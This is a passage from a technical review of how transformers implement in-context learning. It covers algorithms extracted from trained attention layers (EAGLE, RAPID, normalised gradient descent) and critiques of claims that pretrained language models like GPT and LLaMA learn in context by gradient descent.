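The visible block A was 18 × 18, and D was 2 × 2. The matrices had rank 10, and their largest singular value was around 1,000 times their smallest non-zero one. Half of the matrices had added noise. The loss was the squared error on D, with no term based on any algorithm.

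Lutz and colleagues trained separate networks in three settings. In the unconstrained setting, attention could use the whole visible matrix. In the computation-limited setting, the queries and keys had only five entries. In the distributed setting, the data was split across several simulated machines, and attention was confined to each machine's own part.

#### From weights to a formula

The four weight matrices of an attention head matter only through two products. One, W_QK, determines how strongly two rows match. The other, W_VP, determines what attention adds to a row. In the unconstrained network both were nearly diagonal after training:

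- W_QK had one value, α₁, on its first 18 diagonal entries and zero on the other two.
- W_VP had a value α₂ on its first 18 diagonal entries and α₃ on the other two.

With these weights, the match between two upper rows is an entry of α₁AAᵀ, and the match between a lower and an upper row is an entry of α₁BAᵀ. A mask stops rows from attending to the lower rows. Attention then multiplies the matches by α₂A for the left columns and α₃C for the right ones. The products α₁α₂ and α₁α₃ scale with one over the square of A's largest singular value, s_max, so Lutz and colleagues wrote the layer with two constants, η and γ, and ρ = 1/s_max²:

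A ← A − ηρAAᵀA

B ← B − ηρBAᵀA

C ← C − γρAAᵀC

D ← D + γρBAᵀC

They named this update EAGLE, for Emergent Algorithm for Global Low-rank Estimation. The first two lines improve the conditioning of the rows, the third turns the measurements into residuals, and the fourth builds up the prediction. The plus sign in the last line comes from their convergence proof, but their algorithm listing has a minus sign, which would store the prediction with its sign reversed, as von Oswald and colleagues did.

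The networks started with eight heads per layer, but removing all except one hardly changed the test error. The distributed network needed one head per machine. Lutz and colleagues also set small weights to zero and replaced the rest with a few shared values, checking that the networks stayed accurate.

They then ran the extracted formula alongside the trained network and compared the full matrices after each of four layers. The largest mean squared difference per entry was about 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ in the unconstrained case, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ in the distributed case and 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ in the computation-limited case.

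The match is close, but less close than the small error makes it look, because the entries of the input matrices have a mean square on the order of 0.1. The layers also shrink A as they go, so the relative error is larger in later layers. Lutz and colleagues also simplified the formula by fixing γ at 1.92 times η. The resulting squared prediction error was 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, about a third of the trained network's own error of 10⁻³. The formula accounts for most, but not all, of what the network does.

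#### The same update under the other two limits

In the distributed network, each machine ran the same update on its own A and B. It sent out only the changes it computed for C and D, which the machines then averaged. Training produced this low-communication scheme even though the loss did not penalise communication.

The computation-limited network could not have 18 equal diagonal entries, because its W_QK had rank five. Its weights resembled a random projection S onto five dimensions, and the layer applied the update with AS in place of A wherever it compared rows. This interpretation is less exact, because the update requires the same projection in both products, but the two trained versions differed by 28% after rescaling.

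*A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (2026), a later example from a softmax model, describes a two-number update that also preserves the linear system while improving its conditioning.

### How the update evens out singular values

The first line of EAGLE acts on each singular value s of A separately:

s → s(1 − ηs²/s_max²)

If A has singular values 1 and 0.1 and η is 0.5, the first step halves the larger value to 0.5 but reduces the smaller one by only 0.5%, to 0.0995. Their ratio falls from 10 to about 5.0. The second step gives 0.25 and 0.0975, a ratio of about 2.6. The table compares this with η = 1/3, the value in Lutz and colleagues' convergence theorem.

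| Steps | Ratio with η = 0.5 | Ratio with η = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.03 | 6.69 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 4.49 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 3.05 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 2.11 |
| 6 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 1.03 | 1.002 |

The larger η is faster at first, but at the fourth step it overshoots, making the initially smaller value the larger one, and it makes little progress after that. With η = 1/3, if the smaller value is a fraction r of the larger one, each step changes that fraction to r(3 − r²)/2. If r is below 1 by a small amount e, the next step reduces the gap to about 1.5e², which is why the last few steps are so effective. Lutz and colleagues prove second-order convergence for η = 1/3 and γ = 1.

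The trained networks had η near 1 and γ near 1.9. Lutz and colleagues found that the trained weights were scaled to the largest singular value in a whole training batch of 1,024 matrices. The weights are the same for every prompt, so they can't contain each matrix's own norm. If s_max were each matrix's own largest singular value, η = 1 would send that value to zero in the first layer. With the batch scaling, a matrix whose largest singular value is 58% of the batch maximum effectively has η = 1/3, and one at 71% has η = 0.5.

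Matrices close to the batch maximum lose most of their largest singular value, which makes the remaining error in that direction hard to correct. This fits the occasional spikes in training loss, which Lutz and colleagues attribute to matrices with unusually large norms. A high η is still reasonable for a network with few layers because it lets singular values that are small relative to the batch maximum grow by up to 2.6 times per layer, compared with 1.5 times at η = 1/3. As with the trained step sizes for gradient descent, the best settings for a short run differ from those that guarantee convergence in a long one. The convergence theorem therefore applies to the extracted algorithm when it uses different constants, not to the trained network.

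### Preconditioned gradient descent or matrix inversion?

Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that EAGLE is the same update as GD++ when D is a single number. They object to the older name because they consider the method "closer to a Newton-Schulz conditioning loop wrapped around direct prediction" than to gradient descent. Newton-Schulz iterations compute inverses and related matrices using only matrix multiplication. They include Iterative Newton, the method in Fu and colleagues' comparison.

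The algebra supports both descriptions. Let Hₖ be the product of all the matrices G = I − ηρAᵀA from the layers before layer k. Rewriting the update for the original rows gives

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + γρHₖ²Aᵀ(b − Axₖ)

This is exactly a gradient step on the original squared error, preconditioned by Hₖ². In the two-column example, with η = 1/3 and γ = 1, the matrix γρHₖ² multiplies by 0.625 in the direction where AᵀA has eigenvalue 1.6, which is the correct inverse from the first layer. In the direction with eigenvalue 0.4, the correct inverse is 2.5, and the first five layers multiply by 0.625, 1.18, 1.89, 2.38 and 2.495. The preconditioner therefore becomes an increasingly accurate inverse of AᵀA. Calling the algorithm "preconditioned gradient descent" or "implicit matrix inversion" doesn't change any prediction about the network, as long as both names refer to this formula.

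The connection with Newton–Schulz needs some care. With η = 1/3, and with A rescaled after each step so that its largest singular value is 1, the first line of EAGLE becomes

A ← ½(3I − AAᵀ)A

Lutz and colleagues describe this as the Newton–Schulz iteration for approximate matrix inversion. But it drives every non-zero singular value of A towards 1, so the inverse appears only in the accumulated product Hₖ², not in A itself. The trained constants also differ from those that give this exact form.

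Lutz and colleagues also object that gradient descent searches for a parameter, here x, while the network only transforms data and is trained without reference to x. This too is a difference of description. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that after every layer of a linear-attention network of this kind, the prediction is a linear function of the original new row, whatever the weights are. The coefficients of that function can always be called xₖ, and Lutz and colleagues give an equivalent version of EAGLE that updates such an estimate explicitly. Because even an untrained network has an estimate of x at every layer, finding one is not evidence of gradient descent.

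Their third objection does include a testable claim. They say earlier work splits the method into a conditioning phase followed by a single gradient step, which would keep the prediction at zero until the last layer. The trained weights change C and D at every layer, so this account is wrong for their networks. But von Oswald and colleagues' GD++ formula also makes both changes in every layer, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

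Other disagreements behind the names also have observable consequences:

- Plain gradient descent leaves the rows of A unchanged, while GD++ changes them. In a linear-attention network, one can check this directly.
- A preconditioner stored in the weights can't adapt to directions that change from prompt to prompt. One computed from the prompt can.
- Iterative Newton squares the error in each direction at every step. GD++ multiplies it by a factor that depends on how well conditioned A has become. The two have the same long-run rate but different errors after each layer, so comparing GPT-2's layers with GD++ as well as with Newton's method could help to separate them.

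As published, EAGLE also differs from GD++ in that it computes ρ from the largest singular value of each matrix, whereas GD++ uses fixed trained coefficients. Multiplying A and B by three leaves the correct D unchanged, and EAGLE recalculates ρ and gives the same answer as before. In a network with fixed weights, however, the changes to A become nine times as large relative to A, and for many matrices the singular values grow instead of shrinking. Von Oswald and colleagues saw their trained layer fail in a similar way on enlarged inputs. On this point GD++, the older description, fits the trained networks better, because their weights can't adjust to the size of each matrix.

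## Softmax transformers that learned a different update from the expected one

Most of the update rules in the previous section come from networks without the softmax. Standard softmax attention is harder to analyse because its layers don't compute polynomials. In 2026, researchers extracted explicit updates from softmax networks trained on linear systems and on classification. None of these updates was plain gradient descent. But the researchers had simplified or altered the networks, which makes it harder to tell how much of each update came from training alone.

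### Random rotations at every layer

*A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (November 2026), by three of the four researchers who extracted EAGLE and a new colleague, trained transformers on noiseless linear systems with 15 measurements and 15 unknowns. The entries of A and of the new row q were standard normal, and x* was scaled so that the correct answer, qx*, had variance 1. The inputs followed von Oswald and colleagues' format, in which the last position holds q and an entry p, and the prediction is −p. Each layer had one softmax attention head and no feed-forward network, and the loss was the squared error of the prediction.

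The researchers first compared the networks' errors with those of two classical methods, gradient descent and conjugate gradients. Gradient descent used the best constant step size for each number of steps. Conjugate gradients chooses each direction so that a new step doesn't undo the progress of earlier ones. Neither method had the same error as the network when it took as many steps as the network had layers. At 30 layers, the errors of separately trained networks on the same problems had a correlation of about 0.8 with each other, but below 0.5 with those of either classical method.

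The low correlation with conjugate gradients is uninformative at that depth. Without rounding, conjugate gradients would solve a 15-dimensional system exactly in 15 steps, so its errors after 30 steps are mostly rounding errors. The comparison also omits GD++ and Newton's method, which had matched earlier networks better than gradient descent did.

A network can run a simple algorithm but store its vectors in rotated coordinates, with a different rotation at each layer. Its weights then look disordered, which is a common obstacle to finding out what the layers compute. The researchers used a symmetry of the problem to remove this freedom in the choice of coordinates. For any orthogonal matrices U and V, replacing A with UAV, b with Ub and q with qV leaves the correct answer unchanged, because the new system has the solution Vᵀx* and (qV)(Vᵀx*) = qx*. V changes the coordinates of every row,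 and U replaces each example with a mixture of all the examples.

At every layer, the researchers drew a new random U and V, applied attention to the rotated data, rotated the result back and added it to the original data. A layer that relied on particular coordinates would fail, because it would get different ones each time. They used the rotations in both training and testing.

### An update with two numbers per layer

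As in the extraction of EAGLE, the researchers read the update from the products W_QK, which determines how attention matches rows, and W_VP, which determines what it adds. After training, W_QK was close to a multiple γ of the identity on the 15 entries of each row and close to zero for the measurement. W_VP was close to a multiple α of the identity on all 16 entries, including the measurement.

Suppose the weights have exactly this form. Let G = AAᵀ be the Gram matrix, which contains the inner product of every pair of rows. The rotated rows have inner products UGUᵀ, since V cancels. Attention weights the rows by the softmax of γ times these numbers, and the layer computes

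K = softmax(γUGUᵀ) and C = I + αUᵀKU

A ← CA and b ← Cb

The layer thus applies the same transformation, C, to the rows and the measurements. If b = Ax*, then Cb = CAx*, so x* also solves the new system. The entries of K are positive and each row sums to one, so K has no eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value, and C is invertible when |α| < 1. The new system then has the same solution as the old one but a different Gram matrix, CGCᵀ, so the layer can act as a preconditioner.

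The same formula explains the network's prediction. Each layer adds a weighted average of the rotated rows to q, and the same weighted average of the rotated measurements to p. Every measurement equals its row times x*, so p equals the total change in q, multiplied by x*. The prediction −p therefore differs from the correct answer by exactly qx*, where q is what remains of the new row after the last layer. If the layers reduce q to zero, the prediction is exact. When α is positive and γ is negative, the softmax gives more weight to rows that point away from q, and adding them tends to shorten q. Better conditioning probably helps because the rows then cover all directions more evenly.

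To test the formula, the researchers substituted it for the trained weights in all 30 layers, replacing about 30,000 numbers with 60. They ran both versions on the same new problems with the same random rotations. The squared correlation (R²) between the two sets of predictions was above 0.98. Multiplying one set of predictions by a constant wouldn't change R², so the change in accuracy matters too. The mean squared error changed by 0.0064, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1. The condition number of G also followed a similar path in both versions. This is good evidence that the formula describes the trained network, with the rotations in place, on problems like those it was trained on.

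### Which layers improve the conditioning

The median condition number of G fell from roughly 3,000 at the start to below 10 at the best layer, although the loss did not directly reward lowering it. These figures are the squares of the condition numbers of A, which fell from about 55 to about 3.

A layer usually lowers the condition number if α and γ have opposite signs and |α| is below 1. About 80% of layers met both conditions, and the median layer among them lowered the condition number on 95.5% of test problems. The rule is empirical and has exceptions, even among layers that meet both conditions.

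The condition number also rose at some layers, particularly near the end. The researchers attribute this to the training loss, which covers only the final prediction. In the extracted formula, the last layer updates q using the rows it receives, so its own change to those rows comes too late to affect the prediction and can worsen the conditioning without increasing the loss.

The sign rule also connects this update with GD++. Without the softmax, U would cancel as V does, and C would equal I + αγG. When α and γ have opposite signs, this is exactly how GD++ changes the rows. With the softmax and small γ, the layer combines a change of this kind with a stretch along one random direction. The new update is therefore closer to GD++ than it appears from the comparison with gradient descent and conjugate gradients, although with the softmax it also depends on the rotation U.

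The two-column example shows how much U matters. The rows of A are (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), and G has a condition number of 4. Suppose α is 0.5 and γ is −1, which satisfies the sign rule. If U is the identity, the layer makes the rows more nearly parallel and raises the condition number to 9.9. If U instead reverses the sign of the second row, the inner product of the two rows changes from 0.48 to −0.48, and the same layer lowers the condition number to 2.4. In both cases, (1, 0) still solves the new system.

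### RAPID, an algorithm based on the update

The extracted C depends only on G and U, so one can apply the update to any symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, whether or not it came from a set of rows. The researchers turned it into a standalone algorithm called RAPID, which contains no trained parameters. Starting from such a matrix G, each step of RAPID does the following:

1. It mixes the coordinates with a random orthogonal matrix that a computer can apply quickly, made of random sign flips and a fixed transform called the Walsh–Hadamard transform.
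2. In each row i, it finds the smallest entry off the diagonal, in column j.
3. It adds a small multiple α of row j to row i, then does the same with the columns.

The algorithm also keeps the product of all these transformations, which is the preconditioner.

The researchers explain why this helps with a matrix whose eigenvalues all equal 1 except for one, λ. For small α, adding α times row j to row i, with the matching column operation, changes λ by about

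2αλGᵢⱼ / (λ − 1)

If Gᵢⱼ is negative, this lowers λ when λ is above 1 and raises it when λ is below 1, so λ moves towards the other eigenvalues in both cases. Mixing is necessary because a matrix may start with no negative entries, as in the two-column example. The calculation doesn't include changes in the other eigenvalues, so it doesn't guarantee that a step lowers the condition number.

The main practical test used 31 matrices from SuiteSparse, a public collection of matrices from real applications. The researchers selected them by size (100 to 6,000 rows) and condition number (1,000 to 1,000,000), without regard to how well RAPID did on them. They first rescaled each matrix by its diagonal, a standard preconditioner that takes very little computation. RAPID lowered the condition number of all 31 matrices at each of six step counts from 10 to 500. The table gives averages, including the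 number of conjugate gradient iterations needed to bring the residual below 0.2% of the length of the right-hand side.

| RAPID steps | Condition number | Conjugate gradient iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94,992 | 266 |
| 10 | 82,688 | 251 |
| 100 | 35,443 | 145 |
| 500 | 4,600 | 41 |

On each of four families of artificial matrices with 1,024 rows, RAPID reduced the average condition number from about 10,000 to between 4.8 and 6.1 after 500 steps, although one family got slightly worse over the first ten steps. Nyström preconditioning, an established randomised method, worked very well on one family but much less well on two others.

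RAPID is not yet a faster way to solve a system. On a dense matrix with d rows, a RAPID step takes on the order of d² log d operations, compared with d² for a conjugate gradient iteration. Running 500 RAPID steps to save 225 conjugate gradient iterations would therefore take more computation than it saves for a single right-hand side, though the preconditioner can be reused for others. The researchers also stored the SuiteSparse matrices in dense form. The original matrices are mostly zeros, so each conjugate gradient iteration on them takes far fewer operations, but RAPID's mixing would fill in those zeros. The researchers leave a full comparison of running times to future work.

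A modified version provably reaches any fixed target condition number on every symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The expected number of steps grows like d log d log κ, where κ is the initial condition number. This version uses uniformly random rotations and searches for the smallest entry only within a small block of each row. Changing the rotations makes little difference, but restricting the search slows the algorithm considerably. After 100 steps on matrices with 2,048 rows, the practical version had reduced the condition number by 43% to 72%, and the version with blocks by only 1% to 16%.

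### What the researchers added

The researchers describe this work as a transformer discovering a numerical algorithm. Several parts of the algorithm came from them instead.

| Part | Trained network | RAPID |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Random rotations, imposed at every layer | Sign flips and a fast transform |
| Rows added to each row | A softmax average of all rows | One row, never the row itself |
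| Size of α | Trained, mostly close to 1 | Set by a formula, at most about 0.12 for 1,024 rows |
| Change to the Gram matrix | CGCᵀ | CGCᵀ |

The random mixing comes entirely from the intervention, not from the network's weights, and in the two-column example the same weights help or harm depending on the draw. Choosing a single row is a design decision that saves computation. The idea came from the softmax, which puts nearly all its weight on one row when the scores are very large, but the trained layers used the ordinary softmax.

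The intervention also explains much of the weights' simple form. A random V makes it useless to favor particular coordinates, and the only matrices that treat all coordinates alike are multiples of the identity. But the rotations leave the measurement entry unchanged, so training determined how the weights handle it. W_QK could have used it to match rows, and W_VP could have scaled it differently from the rest. In the trained networks, the measurements hardly affected the matching, and W_VP scaled them by nearly the same α as the rows. This shared scaling preserves the solution. Training also determined the signs and sizes of α and γ.

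So training found an update that preserves the solution and improves the conditioning when separate random rotations supply the mixing. It is an open question whether a softmax transformer would learn this update without the rotations, because the researchers report no network trained on linear systems without them.

### The classification study and its evidence on symmetry

The best reply to this objection comes from an earlier study of classification by some of the same researchers. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained softmax transformers with and without an imposed symmetry and compared them.

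Each prompt contained 64 examples with seven features each. Each of the three classes had a hidden direction, and an example belonged to the class whose direction it matched best. The network had to classify a new point. For the symmetric networks, the researchers randomly shuffled the order of the features and of the class labels in every layer during training only, then undid the shuffle before adding the layer's output.

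They compared the two kinds of network in three ways:

- The probability that each network gave to the correct class. After averaging over five training runs of each kind, the two sets of probabilities agreed with an R² above 0.98 on 10,000 problems.
- The way the output changed with small changes to the new point, which describes the decision rule nearby. The rank correlation was above 0.95.
- The influence of each example in the prompt on the output. The rank correlation was about 0.8.

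Imposing this symmetry changed the networks' behaviour very little. On the last two measures, a symmetric network agreed with an unconstrained one about as well as two unconstrained networks from different runs agreed with each other. The correlations fell to nearly zero when the researchers compared different prompts. The two kinds of network also had almost the same accuracy across different depths, numbers of examples and numbers of features.

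It made the weights much easier to read. With the features in the rows of A and the labels in the rows of a matrix Y, the extracted update is

K = softmax(αAAᵀ + γYYᵀ)

A ← A + α′KA and Y ← Y + γ′KY

where each row of Y is first shifted so that its entries sum to zero. Examples with similar features or the same label match strongly, and each one moves along the average of its matches. The new point does the same and gradually collects a label. Lutz and colleagues compare this to mean shift, a clustering method that repeatedly moves points towards nearby averages. They call gradient descent "a misleading abstraction" for this task, because gradient descent adjusts a classifier while the data stay fixed.

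The formula, which has four numbers per layer, approximates the outputs of the unconstrained networks well but not fully, with an R² of about 0.9. Allowing one more number in each weight matrix raised the R² to about 0.96. Networks retrained with 30% of the labels wrong, or with classes defined by the nearest of several centres, learned similar weights.

The update also suggested that unlabelled examples should help, since they still show where the clusters are. In prompts with eight labelled examples, adding up to 120 unlabelled ones raised accuracy from about 75% to more than 80%. Replacing the unlabelled examples with random noise removed the advantage over a standard linear classifier.

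#### Whether the evidence carries over to linear systems

The classification study supports using V in the November networks, but not U. Shuffling the features or the labels only renames coordinates. Once the weights have the extracted form, the shuffle cancels, so the researchers could remove it after training without changing what the network computes. V cancels from the update for linear systems in the same way.

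U doesn't cancel, because it mixes the examples before the softmax acts on their inner products. Reordering the examples would only reorder the softmax's output, but mixing them changes the values themselves. The November networks therefore compute something different with U than without it, even after training.

The comparisons would also be weaker evidence for linear systems. There the prompt determines the answer exactly, so any two accurate networks must make nearly the same predictions. Their outputs must also respond to changes in q in nearly the same way, since the correct response is always x*. In the classification task, the examples don't fully determine the class boundaries, so accurate methods can disagree more. Even so, two different algorithms could both come close to the best possible classifier, and the study didn't include a control comparing a transformer with a different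 accurate method on these measures.

A direct test would train networks on linear systems with V alone and with neither rotation. If the median condition number still fell from thousands to below 10, the case that transformers learn preconditioning of this kind would be much stronger. Comparing the networks' errors, as the researchers did for separate runs with rotations, would also help because accurate networks can still make different mistakes.

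### A layer trained to imitate gradient descent

In the theoretical paper *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (May 2026), Zhang and Cao described a softmax layer that learns a different algorithm from the one used to train it. They studied classification with two classes, where the label of each row aᵢ is the sign of aᵢx* (1 or −1) and x* is a hidden vector of length one.

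The network has to output an estimate of x*, which counts as correct if it points in the right direction. The task is adapted from a regression task in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), where the network also outputs the hidden vector instead of a prediction for a new row. The last position of the input has separate entries for the estimate, x.

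Let zᵢ be row i multiplied by its label, so that x classifies example i correctly when zᵢx is positive. Zhang and Cao use the exponential loss, a close relative of the usual logistic loss:

E(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ exp(−zᵢx)

Gradient descent moves x along (1/m) Σᵢ exp(−zᵢx)zᵢ, which gives the most weight to the examples that x classifies worst. Dividing this by E(x) gives

Σᵢ sᵢzᵢ, with sᵢ = exp(−zᵢx) / Σⱼ exp(−zⱼx)

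The numbers sᵢ are the softmax of the scores −zᵢx, so one attention head can compute this sum exactly by using these scores and returning a multiple of the weighted average.

Zhang and Cao prove that L layers with such weights carry out exactly L steps of

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α∇E(xₖ)/E(xₖ)

for every prompt and every starting point, with a step size α that can differ between layers. They call this normalised gradient descent, following a convention in the literature, although the standard version divides by the length of the gradient instead of the loss. The update is also plain gradient descent on log E, because the gradient of log E is ∇E/E. The choice of name therefore depends on which function one regards as the objective.

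#### What training can and cannot choose

The second theorem concerns training a single layer to output one ordinary gradient step, x₀ − α∇E(x₀), from a random starting vector x₀ of length one. The loss is the average squared distance from the layer's output to this target. The features are normally distributed with variance σ², the hidden direction is uniformly random, and the number of examples must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of features. Training starts with all weights at zero and uses gradient descent with a small learning rate.

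Under these conditions, every block of the weight matrices stays at zero except for two, which remain multiples of the identity. One, C₁, scales the attention output, and the other, C₂, scales the scores. They converge at a linear rate to values close to

C₁ = αeᵟ and C₂ = 1, where δ = σ²/2

For any positive C₁ and C₂, the layer computes an exact step of normalised gradient descent on rows multiplied by C₂, with step size C₁/C₂. So the trained layer performs normalised gradient descent, even though all its training targets came from ordinary gradient descent.

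Zhang and Cao conclude that transformers may discover algorithms instead of only imitating them, although this layer could not have imitated the teacher's algorithm, ordinary gradient descent. Its softmax weights always sum to one, whereas the weights in a gradient step sum to E(x), which varies with x. If every zᵢ were the same vector, the gradient step would still depend on x, but the layer's update would not. Training therefore only had to find the best substitute the layer could implement.

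The trained value of C₁ fits this explanation. When there are many features, a random x₀ is nearly perpendicular to x*, and E(x₀) is typically close to eᵟ. The layer can't calculate the loss for each prompt, so it multiplies α by this typical initial loss instead. On its training inputs, its update is close to an ordinary gradient step.

Applying the layer repeatedly reveals the difference. Suppose σ is 1 and x has improved until two examples have zᵢx equal to 3 and 4. The loss is then 0.034, so an ordinary gradient step is very short. The trained layer still takes a step suited to a loss of about 1.65, roughly 48 times as long as the gradient step.

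The longer steps are an advantage for this task. If some direction separates the two classes perfectly, both methods converge in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest examples as far as possible from the boundary. Ji and Telgarsky proved in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* (2019) that normalised steps reduce the error in direction at a rate of ln(m)/t after t steps. Ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size has a rate of ln(m)/ln(t). Halving the bound means doubling the number of steps for the normalised method and squaring it for ordinary gradient descent.

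#### Experiments with repeated layers

Zhang and Cao trained single layers with three to five examples per feature, far fewer than the theorem's condition suggests. The loss still fell close to zero, and C₁ and C₂ ended near the predicted values. They applied the trained layers repeatedly to prompts with 500 examples whose features came from other distributions. The estimates stayed very close to those of normalised gradient descent and approached x* faster than ordinary gradient descent. The first theorem already implies this agreement, so the experiment mainly confirms that small errors in the trained weights don't build up.

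Zhang and Cao also ran an experiment that gives better evidence about what training finds. They trained networks that apply one shared layer 5, 10 or 20 times, using x* as the target instead of a teacher algorithm's output. Their training theorem doesn't cover this case. The weights of the 20-step network again had the block pattern needed for normalised gradient descent, and deeper networks had lower error. A network need not run the method that produced its targets, as was also the case with learned ISTA, which Gregor and LeCun trained in 2010 on answers from coordinate descent.

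The choice of loss matters as much as the softmax. For squared error, the gradient weights each row by its residual, which can be negative, while softmax weights are always positive. This helps explain why von Oswald and colleagues came closer to a gradient step with two softmax heads than with one. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) finds that trained softmax attention with several heads approximately takes one gradient step on rows shifted to have mean zero. This is nearly an ordinary gradient step when the prompt is long compared with the number of features. A single head learns a kind of local averaging, which is less accurate.

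The input format also affects which algorithm a network learns. Both 2026 classification studies trained softmax attention without feed-forward networks on data with linear class boundaries, but their networks learned different algorithms. Zhang and Cao included separate entries for an estimate of x* in the input and trained the network to output that estimate. Its layers leave the examples unchanged. The layers in Lutz and colleagues' network move the examples; that network had no such entries and was trained to output only the label of a new point.

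## Looking for named algorithms in pretrained language models

Researchers trained each network described so far on a single kind of task. A language model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, and in-context learning emerges during this training. Language models therefore lack most of what made the earlier networks easy to study.

| | Networks trained on one task | Pretrained language models |
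|---|---|---|
| Problem to solve | Usually has a formula, such as the Lasso cost | Changes with the prompt, often with no formula |
| Source algorithm | Known for unrolled networks | None |
| Place of the current estimate | Often set by the design or the input format | Unknown |
| Data | Usually one simple distribution | Text of many kinds |

Pretrained language models come with no formula for the problem their layers might be solving, so researchers can't check whether a layer lowers the objective. There is also no source algorithm, so researchers have to choose candidates themselves and may miss the right one. They have to search the model's vectors for an estimate, and may find a quantity that the model never uses. Finally, text has no symmetry as simple as the rotations that made the softmax networks of the previous section readable.

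Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, add that networks trained on regression prompts always see input-answer pairs in a fixed format, and that researchers then test them on the same family of problems. Results from such networks needn't carry over to models trained on text. Von Oswald seems to agree. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, he limited his group's claim to attention-only transformers on simple problems and said he was still looking for a way to test it in pretrained models.

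### Attention rewritten as a weight update

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that in-context learning in real language models is implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on new examples.

Their argument starts from attention without the softmax. Let kᵢ and vᵢ be the key and value of the i-th token in the prompt's worked examples, and q the query of the token being processed. Attention then outputs

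W₀q + Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢᵀq) = (W₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

where W₀ collects the contribution of the rest of the prompt. The examples therefore have the same effect as adding Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ to a weight matrix. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of products, each combining an input vector with an error signal.

The algebra is correct, but it holds for any weights, including random ones. In a gradient step, the error signal has to depend on how wrong the layer's output was for that example, and nothing in the formula makes vᵢ depend on an error. The claim also differs from the one in earlier sections, where von Oswald and colleagues meant gradient descent on a small regression problem, with one step per layer. Here, each layer makes its own update to its own attention weights. Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't show that successive layers are iterations of one algorithm.

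To support this claim, Dai, Sun and colleagues compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning in GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They used six text classification datasets and at most 32 examples per prompt. Fine-tuning made one pass through the same examples and changed only the key and value matrices. In-context learning gave the right answer on 86% of the test items that fine-tuning had corrected in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. The two methods also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes.

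The first result is weak evidence because in-context learning was usually much more accurate than fine-tuning. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model classified 70.5% correctly without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. Almost any method with 92.7% accuracy would correctly classify most of the reviews that fine-tuning corrected.

### The same scores from untrained models

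Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in the cosine measure. Dai, Sun and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length one before subtracting the output without examples. The subtraction therefore leaves some of the output without examples in each result, which makes unrelated changes look similar. For example, if two unrelated changes are each √3 times as long as the output without examples, and perpendicular to it and to each other, their true similarity is zero. The rescaled measure gives 0.25, higher than either reported average. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average similarity was 0.10.

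They then repeated the comparison on a model with random weights, which can't learn in context. Its similarity in attention outputs was at least as high as the trained model's on four of five datasets. On a corrected measure of attention weights, the trained model scored higher on three of five, by a large margin on one. So training may have produced some similarity in where the model attends, but the similarity in attention outputs seems to come mostly from the architecture.

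A more basic objection from Deutch and colleagues is that fine-tuning computes a layer's update backwards from the final output, so the update depends on later layers, while a layer in a forward pass can use only what earlier layers have computed. They tried a version of gradient descent without this conflict, in which each layer predicts the next word from its own output and trains on its own error. This raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and that of attention weights from 0.27 to 0.34, which are both still low.

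Their objection doesn't apply to gradient descent on a regression problem in the prompt, because computing that gradient requires only the rows and the current residuals, which earlier layers can supply.

### Comparing outputs in LLaMA

Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on four text classification datasets. They either put one to eight examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples for 200 passes. In some runs they fine-tuned the whole model, and in others only the value matrix of a single layer. They then compared the ten most probable next tokens under each method.

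The lists from in-context learning and fine-tuning had less in common than two lists from in-context learning with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. A model fine-tuned on eight examples classified 42% of news articles correctly. With 512 examples it reached 69%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples.

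This is good evidence that in-context learning is not equivalent to fine-tuning the model until it converges, but weaker evidence against gradient descent in general. When Shen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes, most pairs also had little in common, so two runs of gradient descent can fail the same test. The 200 passes are also a poor match for a forward pass through a few dozen layers, since the answer after a short run can be very different from the converged one. And if the model runs gradient descent on some small problem encoded in its weights, fine-tuning one value matrix may not imitate it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search all the possible sub-models.

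LLaMA's sensitivity to the order of the examples in a prompt separately rules out an exact match with gradient descent on a whole batch, which gives the same result in any order. Its predictions varied more with order than those of models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two standard training methods. An approximate version of batch gradient descent could still depend on order, because each position in LLaMA receives information only from the positions before it.

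Shen and colleagues' argument from the weights is less convincing. If LLaMA used the gradient-descent weights that von Oswald and colleagues constructed, more than 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices would be zero. The real matrices have far fewer zeros, but storing the same vectors in rotated coordinates would fill in the construction's zeros without changing what the layer computes. Shen and colleagues conclude only that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

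### Pretrained models on hidden Markov sequences

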